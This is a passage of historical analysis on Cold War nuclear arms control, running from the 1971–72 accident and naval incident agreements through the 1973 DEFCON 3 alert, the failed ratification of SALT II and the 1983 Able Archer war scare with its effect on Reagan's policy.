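The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The limits on offensive weapons had less effect. Kieninger writes that the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. This confirmed Smith's point about the permitted channels and undercut Haig's comparison, which had depended on Moscow not deploying MIRVs.

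### Accidents and incidents at sea

Two smaller agreements dealt with dangers that the Cuban crisis had exposed, when an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace and American forces harassed the Soviet submarine B-59. Accidents continued after the crisis. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, near a radar station used to detect Soviet missiles. If one of the bombs had exploded, American commanders might have mistaken the explosion for the start of a Soviet attack.

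In the accidents agreement of 30 September 1971, each government promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each would immediately tell the other about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk, and give notice of test launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other's. They could use the hotline for urgent warnings.

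The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with naval harassment, which had also continued. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. The agreement required ships to keep clear of the other navy's formations and barred them from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its vessels. It also barred aircraft from simulating attacks on ships, and required officers from the two navies to meet every year to review incidents. These rules would have restrained the crews who harassed B-59 on the surface, but they did not regulate the hunting of submerged submarines.

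Both agreements took effect on signature. Neither reduced weapons, and both governments had an obvious interest in avoiding an accidental war. Yet they took nine years after the Cuban missile crisis to conclude one and almost ten to conclude the other. The crisis had shown them the dangers, but they agreed on rules only when relations were improving and their negotiators were already meeting regularly.

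### A treaty without a scare

SALT I shows that a nuclear crisis between the superpowers is not necessary for a major arms control agreement. Nixon still remembered the Cuban missile crisis, but the lesson he drew from it was the value of nuclear superiority rather than the danger of war. In March 1972 he recalled that the crisis had been "no contest" because the United States had a ten-to-one advantage, and regretted that this advantage had gone. On 6 May he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. He wanted a success before the election and a limit on the Soviet build-up, and neither aim required him to be more afraid of nuclear war than before.

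The recent fighting on the Chinese border alarmed Soviet leaders and may have made them more eager for good relations with Washington, which suggests that a crisis with one rival can help negotiations with another. But they had agreed to discuss missiles before the fighting began. In the year between Kosygin's reluctance at Glassboro and his acceptance of talks, the Soviet Union had no nuclear confrontation with the United States, but it came much closer to parity.

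## The 1973 nuclear alert and the decline of détente

On 22 June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev promised that their governments would consult urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear war. Four months later, during a war in the Middle East, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces before answering a letter from Brezhnev. The danger passed within days, and no major new agreement followed. Détente then declined until January 1980, when President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on SALT II.

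### The promise to consult

The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* did not limit any weapons. In Article II, each government agreed not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or any other country in circumstances that might endanger international peace. Article IV required the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a dispute anywhere seemed to involve a risk of nuclear war between them. The agreement did not define such a risk or set out what would follow if consultations failed, and it did not affect existing alliances.

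Brezhnev originally wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Washington refused because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet conventional attack. After a year of negotiation, the two countries agreed only to general promises.

The night after the signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late in California. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), Brezhnev warned them that war might break out in the Middle East unless the two powers pushed for negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening.

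### 24 and 25 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October to recover land they had lost in 1967. Moscow flew weapons to the Arab states, and Washington flew them to Israel. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, negotiated a ceasefire in Moscow, and the UN Security Council adopted it on 22 October. He then stopped in Tel Aviv, where, in Burr's judgement, he all but gave the Israelis permission to violate it. Israeli forces soon surrounded Egypt's Third Army near the Suez Canal and cut off its supplies. On 23 October Brezhnev complained to Nixon of Israeli "treachery" and hinted that Nixon knew the reasons for it (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*).

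The next day Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, asked both superpowers to send troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. At 3.40 p.m. Washington time Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that the United States would "totally oppose" a joint force. Early that evening Dobrynin said Moscow would support a UN resolution to create one. Kissinger replied, "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one."

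Just before 10 p.m. Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and dictated a new letter to Nixon. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973) proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting alone.

Nixon had gone to bed, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, would not wake him. At 10.20 p.m. Kissinger told Haig that the Soviets had found "a cripple facing impeachment" and asked why they should not go in. Twenty minutes later Kissinger, the defence secretary James Schlesinger and other senior officials met as the Washington Special Action Group, the committee that handled crises. The Soviet airlift to Egypt had paused, and the officials feared that Moscow was freeing the aircraft to carry troops.

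At 11.41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, the highest state of peacetime readiness. Crews on Guam loaded B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons, according to Air & Space's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"*. When the group heard that some East German units had also gone on alert, it alerted an American airborne division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

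At 5.40 a.m. the Soviet embassy received a reply in Nixon's name that he had not seen. The letter rejected a joint force, warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences" and accused Moscow of threatening to break Article II of the June agreement. But Article IV required immediate consultation, and the United States had raised its nuclear readiness six hours before replying. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking it, and there is little sign that the agreement restrained either that night.

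The Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, had begun meeting at 11.30 a.m. Moscow time, or 4.30 a.m. in Washington. Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who attended, described the discussion in *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1993). Brezhnev could not understand why the Americans felt threatened, since he thought his letter had emphasized joint action. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to mobilize in response. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men and occupying the Golan Heights to save Syria. Gromyko and Kosygin opposed sending troops. Brezhnev then suggested not responding to the alert. "Nixon became too nervous," he said, "let us cool him down." Most of his colleagues welcomed the idea.

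Early that afternoon the Security Council created a peacekeeping force that excluded troops from the major powers. At 3.40 p.m. Washington received Brezhnev's answer, which did not address the quarrel over unilateral action. He still insisted that Israel was fighting, and wrote that its aircraft were bombing the city of Ismailia when the American letter arrived (Dobrynin, 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*). But he had sent only 70 observers to Egypt, and he offered to cooperate on enforcing the ceasefire.

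By the evening of 26 October the United States had ended the alert for its long-range bombers and missiles and its air defences. The Third Army was still trapped. Late that night, after another hotline message from Brezhnev, Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador, "You will not be permitted to destroy the army." Israel agreed the next morning to let a supply convoy through. Brezhnev failed to get a joint force but largely got the American pressure on Israel that he had been demanding.

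### Whether the alert deterred Moscow

Nixon believed the alert had worked. At a news conference on 26 October, he said Moscow had been planning to send "a very substantial force" and that firm messages had led to a settlement (The American Presidency Project, *The Situation in the Middle East*). No Soviet army arrived in Egypt, but that does not prove the alert worked, because Moscow may never have intended to send one.

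Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart interviewed several of the five main members of the Special Action Group for *Political utility of nuclear weapons*. They describe the alert as the first time since 1962 that American policymakers had seen a need to manipulate the risk of nuclear war openly. A government can do this without planning to start a war, because raising its readiness makes accidents and misjudgements more likely, and its opponent must then decide whether its own aims are worth the added danger. The interviews are good evidence of what Washington intended, but the participants could not know whether the Soviet Union was planning anything that the alert could deter.

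Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, draw on interviews with officials from both countries. They conclude that the alert was at best irrelevant, because Brezhnev had already ruled out sending forces, and that it angered and humiliated him. They argue that fear of war had restrained Moscow before the alert, since Soviet leaders worried that their troops might meet advancing Israelis and that the fighting could escalate.

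Much of the Soviet evidence consists of recollections, and former officials had reason to play down a threat. Ministers' statements on 25 October are also weak evidence of their earlier plans, because they already knew about the alert. Better evidence comes from Grechko, the leader most willing to use force, who admitted that the army had made none of the necessary preparations. In a 2018 article summarised by Russia Matters, the historian Sergey Radchenko also used newer Soviet evidence and called the episode "simply a case of bad crisis management".

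Washington's fear was still understandable. Brezhnev had threatened to act alone, even if he was bluffing. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA briefings described a Soviet ship suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat on the afternoon of 25 October that the threat was a bluff, but years later he said he had not seen it as one. William Quandt, who by his own account attended most of the group's meetings as a White House official (Quandt 2023), thought Brezhnev was bluffing and later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

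The third explanation is that the alert served Nixon's domestic needs. On 20 October he had forced out the Watergate special prosecutor, and the House Judiciary Committee had begun impeachment proceedings. At least three reporters suggested to Kissinger that the White House had contrived the alert, according to Time's *The Crisis*. Kissinger denied it in public, but he had told Dobrynin that "domestic considerations" had been decisive. Burr calls that claim misleading, and Kissinger had an obvious motive to calm the ambassador.

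Nixon probably did not stage the alert, since he slept through it. He wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm response, and he told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself, but Burr found that he took no part in the discussions. Watergate more likely influenced the officials who met, because they thought Moscow was exploiting a weak president and wanted to show that it could not.

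### Why no new agreement followed

Kennedy and Khrushchev were already writing to each other about disarmament on the day the Cuban crisis ended, whereas the letters of October 1973 were about ceasefire lines and supplies for the Third Army. One reason may be that American leaders were not frightened enough in 1973 to accept terms they had refused before. Lebow and Stein found that Soviet leaders actively worried about war, while the Americans did not think it likely and raised the alert because they were confident it would not escalate.

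The alert also had fewer new measures to prompt, because the hotline already existed, the two governments had just promised to consult, and SALT II negotiations had been under way since November 1972. The negotiators disagreed about numbers and types of missiles, which were unrelated to the crisis in the Middle East. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) argues that the nuclear relationship involved so many institutions and resources that it resisted sudden change, so arms control in the 1970s was usually slow.

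Each side also blamed the other. Brezhnev told Nixon that the alert was meant to pressure the Soviet Union and would not "intimidate us". Washington blamed Brezhnev's threat to act alone. Kissinger had already told his staff on 23 October that the United States was in a "central position" in the Middle East because Moscow's clients had lost. He preferred to use that advantage rather than share it, and went on to lead the peace negotiations himself.

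Nixon argued that without détente "we might have had a major conflict", and that his personal contact with Brezhnev had helped prevent one. Critics saw the same events as proof that détente had failed, since Moscow had armed the attackers and then threatened to intervene. Henry Jackson called Brezhnev's note "brutal". He had also criticized Kissinger for calling the Soviet airlift "moderate", according to the National Security Archive.

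### The agreements of 1974

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 3 July 1974. One was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that Kissinger and Gromyko were still negotiating its details during the summit. The other was a protocol that cut each country's permitted missile defence sites from two to one. Neither country had built a second site, so neither gave up much. Nixon and Brezhnev could not agree on limits for offensive missiles, and Nixon resigned in August.

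His successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. They agreed to limit each country to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The ceilings were equal, as Jackson's 1972 amendment had called for. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that the total include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Jackson then complained that the ceilings were too high, and they left both countries room to add many more warheads.

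Negotiators expected to turn these numbers into a treaty within a year. Instead they argued about American cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and about a new Soviet bomber that Western governments called the Backfire. Moscow said the bomber could not reach the United States on a normal mission and should not count. The Pentagon also caused delays. The Defense Department's Historical Office writes that Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary from November 1975, tried to undermine the talks. In early 1976 Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs opposed a compromise that Kissinger had explored in Moscow, and Ford put it aside.

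The alert contributed little to any of these agreements. The missile talks began before it, and the leaders needed something to sign at a summit they had already planned.

### Trade, Africa and a brigade in Cuba

The first serious damage to détente after the war came from Congress. In 1972 Jackson had proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to help Soviet Jews. Charles Vanik sponsored the measure in the House, which approved it 319 to 80 in December 1973. Kissinger tried to satisfy Jackson with private assurances about emigration, but Gromyko denied in October 1974 that Moscow had promised any increase. Ford signed the Jackson-Vanik amendment into law in January 1975, and Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States that month. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Soviet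 leaders had lost one of the main economic benefits they expected from détente.

Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, during a civil war. The Soviet Union supplied one movement with weapons, and Cuba sent it tens of thousands of troops. The United States had secretly armed that movement's rivals, and South Africa had invaded to help them. In December the Senate voted to cut off the American aid. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union had broken the Basic Principles of 1972, in which both governments rejected attempts to gain an advantage at the other's expense. As Burr points out, neither had followed that principle during the October war. According to the Office of the Historian, Ronald Reagan, who was challenging President Ford for the Republican nomination, charged that the country had slipped behind while it concentrated on détente. In March 1976 Ford stopped using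 the word "détente".

Carter took office in January 1977 determined to conclude SALT II. The editorial commentary in *Letter From President Carter to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* (1977) quotes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, as recalling that Carter supported détente but thought earlier administrations had let Moscow exploit it. In March Carter proposed much deeper cuts than Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok. Brezhnev, who had fought his own military over the Vladivostok limits, rejected the proposal at once. The negotiators eventually returned to similar limits.

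In July 1977, Somalia invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union, which had armed Somalia, switched sides and flew weapons to Ethiopia, whose forces included more than 10,000 Cubans. The Somalis withdrew in March 1978. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wanted a strong American response, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep African conflicts separate from arms control. Brzezinski later wrote that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden." He exaggerated, since the United States and the Soviet Union completed the treaty fifteen months after the Somali withdrawal, but the war made Soviet promises harder to defend in Washington.

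A smaller dispute interrupted the Senate's work on the treaty. On 30 August 1979 Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that the United States had discovered a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Carter said the status quo was "not acceptable", and Church delayed the committee's work. Officials then found that Soviet troops had been there since 1962 and that the Kennedy administration had not insisted that they leave. Carter accepted Moscow's assurance that the unit trained Cubans. The brigade of about 2,600 men had no nuclear weapons and no means of attacking the United States, but the affair set the treaty back several weeks and made the administration look incompetent.

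### SALT II in the Senate

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have lasted until the end of 1985. The table compares its main ceilings with the numbers the two governments exchanged at the signing.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | SALT II | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,400, then 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
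| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs | No separate limit | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 launchers or bombers, but both countries could still have added missiles with MIRVs. The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, which mattered because the largest Soviet missiles could have lifted many more than the ten it allowed.

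The SALT II treaty was in trouble before it was signed. In May 1979 several leading senators said Senate approval was uncertain (NZPA-Reuter's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*), and Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, had not endorsed the treaty. When Carter warned that other countries would see Americans as "warmongers" if the Senate rejected it, Byrd answered that he would not be "intimidated", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Carter Calls for Senate Ratification*. Byrd eventually supported the treaty, although he received many letters and petitions against it from his state (Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*).

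The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by 9 votes to 6, a much narrower margin than the test ban had won in 1963. Nineteen senators then wrote to Carter about serious concerns. Carter's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* lists eight Democrats among the 19, including Sam Nunn. If every senator voted, 34 could defeat the treaty. Carter had already approved the MX missile and promised higher military spending to win support. On 20 December the Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty by 10 votes to 0, with seven abstentions.

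Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days later. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. The American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980) records his view that the treaty was still in the country's interest but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate" to consider it then. Carter and Byrd both stressed that the treaty remained on the Senate's calendar, but it never came to a vote.

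People disagreed at once about whether the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended the SALT II treaty's chances of ratification. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that informal polls had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979. Reagan said the invasion gave Carter a convenient way to avoid losing. Gary Hart, a Democratic senator, thought recent Soviet conduct had made enough of his colleagues likely to vote against the treaty to defeat it. One White House official still hoped for a vote in 1980, but *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) reported that arms control specialists thought ratification that year was unlikely.

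By December the treaty probably lacked the votes to pass, but undecided senators could still have saved it. Carter had won approval for the Panama Canal treaties in 1978 with only one vote to spare, after months in which many people expected him to fail. Further promises on military spending might have won over Nunn and some of his colleagues. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the treaty had no plausible path to 67 votes. The invasion could have this effect only because six years of disputes had left the treaty with so little support.

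The treaty's poor chance of ratification may also have made the invasion more likely. Raymond Garthoff argues that by December 1979 Soviet leaders saw little left in détente to lose. The hope of agreements had kept Brezhnev from cancelling the 1972 summit over Vietnam, but seven years later he had no trade agreement and the treaty was unlikely to be ratified.

### Limits without a treaty

Both governments mostly kept to SALT II anyway. Reagan had campaigned against it, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut existing limits as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. The Joint Chiefs had reason to agree, since the Soviet Union had active production lines and could have added warheads to its large missiles faster than the United States could respond. Moscow did not make the full reduction to 2,250 that the treaty would have required had it been in force. Washington also accused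 Moscow of testing a second new type of land-based missile, which the treaty prohibited, and of encoding data from its test flights.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits. The treaty set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles. The Air Force exceeded it on 28 November by putting a 131st such bomber into service. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired eleven months before that.

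## The 1983 war scare and Reagan's turn to negotiation

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 after campaigning against SALT II, and he began a large military build-up. In the autumn of 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and some Soviet air units went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83. Moscow then walked out of the talks on nuclear missiles. Yet in January 1984 Reagan called for a serious dialogue with the Soviet Union. One explanation is that he had learned how much its leaders feared an American attack.

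### The Korean airliner and the false alarm

The two governments were already arguing about new American missiles. In 1979 NATO had decided to put intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in Western Europe. The first of these Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles were due in late 1983. Soviet officials claimed that the Pershings could hit Moscow with almost no warning. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles. Analysts in the Soviet bloc feared that the United States would one day be able to destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and use SDI to stop the rest.

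On 1 September Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. A Soviet interceptor shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the next day. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, telling an East German colleague that Moscow had been certain the plane was spying.

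On 26 September a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched missiles. If the warning was correct, Moscow had at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, far too few for a surprise attack. Miles argues that commanders who really expected such an attack would have challenged him. This inference is reasonable, but the commanders may have distrusted the system, which was only a year old.

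### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised sending and receiving the messages that would release nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of much larger exercises with real troops. In the 1983 scenario, "Orange" forces, representing the Soviet Union and its allies, invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany. NATO's "Blue" forces responded with a few nuclear strikes, then with many more when the first strikes failed to stop the advance.

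The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four new components in NATO's 1983 exercise. According to a British intelligence report quoted by the Office of the Historian, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises began with NATO's forces already at General Alert, but in 1983 messages sent beforehand moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Soviet listeners could therefore have followed what sounded like preparations for war.

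The exercises before Able Archer 83 may have added to the alarm. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes an airlift during Autumn Forge that brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. Soviet war plans used exercises as cover for an attack, so Soviet officers had reason to suspect that NATO might do the same.

### The Soviet alert

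Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, wrote the most detailed account of the Soviet reaction in January 1989, as he retired. The State Department printed it in an official history in 2021, then removed the 15-page appendix that contained it from the online edition. The National Security Archive republished the pages in November 2025.

In the Office of the Historian's appendix, Perroots describes a 2 November order for Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany to staff their command posts around the clock, arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment received the order, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to fly without its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading a set of weapons it had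 never carried before.

Perroots told his commander that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer, and that there was too little evidence to justify putting American aircraft on a real alert. A month later he saw a second report, on the Soviet air army in Poland, whose alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. Soviet officers could have mistaken an American alert for the attack they were watching for.

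Soviet units also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the forces that would use them. They suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. But American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, and CIA and warning officials who answered Perroots in 1989 noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a similar alert.

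### How afraid Moscow was

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda. Perroots's letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to reexamine this conclusion. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 the board reported that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The government kept the report secret until 2015.

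The board had little doubt that the exercise had worried Moscow but found the depth of the concern "difficult to gauge". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to strike first or to retaliate against a NATO attack. It mainly criticized the 1984 analysts for being too confident, because they knew the United States was not planning a war and assumed Soviet leaders knew it too.

Nate Jones, who led the National Security Archive's effort to get the report released, thinks the danger may have been greater than the documents so far show. In letters reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), he pointed out that British intelligence officers had described the Soviet reaction as "unprecedented". Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, disagreed. He argued that the Soviet General Staff expected any surprise attack to begin with Pershing II missiles, and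 NATO had none ready until December. The older Pershings in West Germany could not reach the Soviet Union. Barrass accepted that many Soviet people were frightened, but believed that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and his military chiefs did not expect a first strike during the exercise.

Miles argues more broadly against the claim that Able Archer nearly led to war, and lists Barrass and Vojtech Mastny among the historians who have reached similar conclusions. He used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. An East German briefing written before the exercise described its scenario accurately and explained that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise was barely over a page long. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency session over the airliner, but at its meeting on 15 November, four days after the exercise,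 it discussed only domestic matters.

Miles also questions the importance of Operation RYaN (from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack"), the Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Andropov, then head of the KGB, introduced it in a speech to KGB officers in March 1981 (National Security Archive, 2018). Intelligence officers were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the evacuation of museums. A computer would combine their reports. But the KGB and its allies did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions about the project had "yet to be taken". Miles concludes that no Soviet leader would have started a war on the basis of such a system.

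Much of the story of the war scare comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He reported that on 8 or 9 November Moscow had sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember it. Miles argues that later writers repeated Gordievsky's account until it looked like evidence from several independent sources.

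This criticism does not apply to the air force alert. According to Perroots, Gordievsky knew nothing about it, and the evidence came mainly from intercepted Soviet communications. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness but calls this a normal response to a large NATO exercise. One of his best arguments is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, which would make no sense if Moscow feared a disguised attack. But the advisory board believed that the alert lasted until about 11 November, when the exercise ended.

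The Soviet evidence is also incomplete. East German and Czechoslovak officers would not necessarily have known what the Soviet General Staff was thinking, and most of the relevant Russian archives are closed. Former Soviet generals told interviewers years later that they had not expected an attack, but Soviet officers expressed more concern at the time. In February 1984 a confidential Soviet military journal published a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression".

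Both sides of the argument may be partly right. Some Soviet air commanders prepared for a possible NATO attack, but the political leaders probably did not expect one. No evidence has appeared that Moscow came close to launching a nuclear strike. The greatest danger was probably that NATO would respond to the Soviet alert with its own.

### Whether fear changed Reagan's mind

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan changed his Soviet policy in January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She traced the change largely to a film about nuclear war, a briefing on American war plans and the Able Archer scare, all in the autumn of 1983.

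In his diary entry for 10 October, Reagan (1983) wrote that *The Day After*, a television drama in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. Before ABC broadcast the film, he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it to show "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

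Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, is the best evidence for Fischer's argument. Reagan had just heard a briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack and called it "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, were discussing new channels to Moscow. The next day Shultz and other officials discussed a speech to clarify American policy, and Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union, began drafting it that month.

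Reagan could have written this without knowing about the Soviet alert. On 16 November his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had told him that recent visitors to the Soviet Union reported great anxiety there. The Office of the Historian found no sign that anyone briefed Reagan on the alert that month, apart from one item in an intelligence digest on 10 November. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent him a memorandum listing the Soviet military measures. According to Jones and colleagues, Reagan "expressed surprise" and called the events "really scary". If the events surprised him in June, they could not have been the main reason for a speech he had given in January.

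In that speech, *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations*, given on 16 January, Reagan (1984) called for dialogue and welcomed a European disarmament conference that would open the next day. The tone was much friendlier than in March 1983, when he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". But in his diary that evening, quoted by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that the aim was to "counter Soviet propaganda" that he was not sincere about peace. Matlock, who drafted the speech, wrote in a memorandum that month that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about a war in the near future and were much more worried about the military balance in five to ten years.

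In December 1988, years before Fischer published her explanation, McFarlane rejected a similar one. He told an official that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the war scare had changed Reagan's policy. By his account, Reagan had always intended to rebuild American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, so the January speech was part of "a long-planned shift". He recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that American officials could not let bother them, or pretending to be afraid in order to influence American policy.

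The National Security Archive thinks Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane's account. The diary does contradict his suggestion that Reagan was prepared to ignore Soviet fear, since Reagan wrote on 18 November that he wanted to reassure Moscow. But Reagan could have meant to negotiate eventually and also become more anxious to start. McFarlane was recalling conversations from five years earlier, and his account made the policy look more orderly than it may have been.

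Events earlier in 1983 support his account of the timing. On 17 January Reagan signed a directive on Soviet policy, and his officials developed a four-part agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. On 15 February Shultz brought Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, to the White House for a private talk with Reagan. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018), Reagan arranged this meeting because British intelligence had told him about Operation RYaN. That is unlikely because the detailed KGB instructions that Gordievsky later smuggled to the West are dated 17 February, two days after the meeting.

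Reagan also stayed out of Able Archer, although the original plan gave him a part. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks he withdrew because he knew Moscow was worried. Miles agrees that the White House wanted to show the exercise was only a rehearsal, and notes that Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs stayed out as well. If so, even before the exercise began, American officials were trying not to alarm Moscow, so they cannot have first learned to do this from the scare.

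The events of autumn 1983 probably made Reagan more interested in how Soviet leaders saw his actions, and may have influenced the tone and timing of his speech. The evidence that they caused him to seek negotiations is much weaker, because he and Shultz had begun doing so months earlier.

### A secret scare

The public knew nothing about the Able Archer alert, whereas Kennedy had announced the Cuban crisis on television. Gordievsky's story first appeared in a book in 1988, after Reagan had signed the INF Treaty. The scare therefore could not have increased public pressure for arms control or made senators more willing to approve a treaty. People had other reasons to be afraid, including the airliner, the new missiles and *The Day After*, which about 100 million Americans watched on 20 November, according to the notes to Reagan's *Diary Entry* for that day.

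The alert could affect policy only through the few leaders and officials who had seen the intelligence, and they disagreed about it. In the spring of 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told her ministers to consider how to reduce the danger that Moscow would misread Western intentions. The British ambassador took these concerns to the State Department, where some officials suspected that London was using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language. When the department asked for a version of the 1984 intelligence estimate to share with NATO allies, it received one with every reference to Able Archer removed.

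### The walkout and the return to Geneva

Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF missile talks in Geneva on 23 November 1983 over new American missiles, whose deployment the West German parliament had approved the day before. On 8 December they ended a round of separate talks on long-range weapons without agreeing on a date for the next one. For the first time in fourteen years, the United States and the Soviet Union had no negotiations under way on limiting their nuclear weapons.

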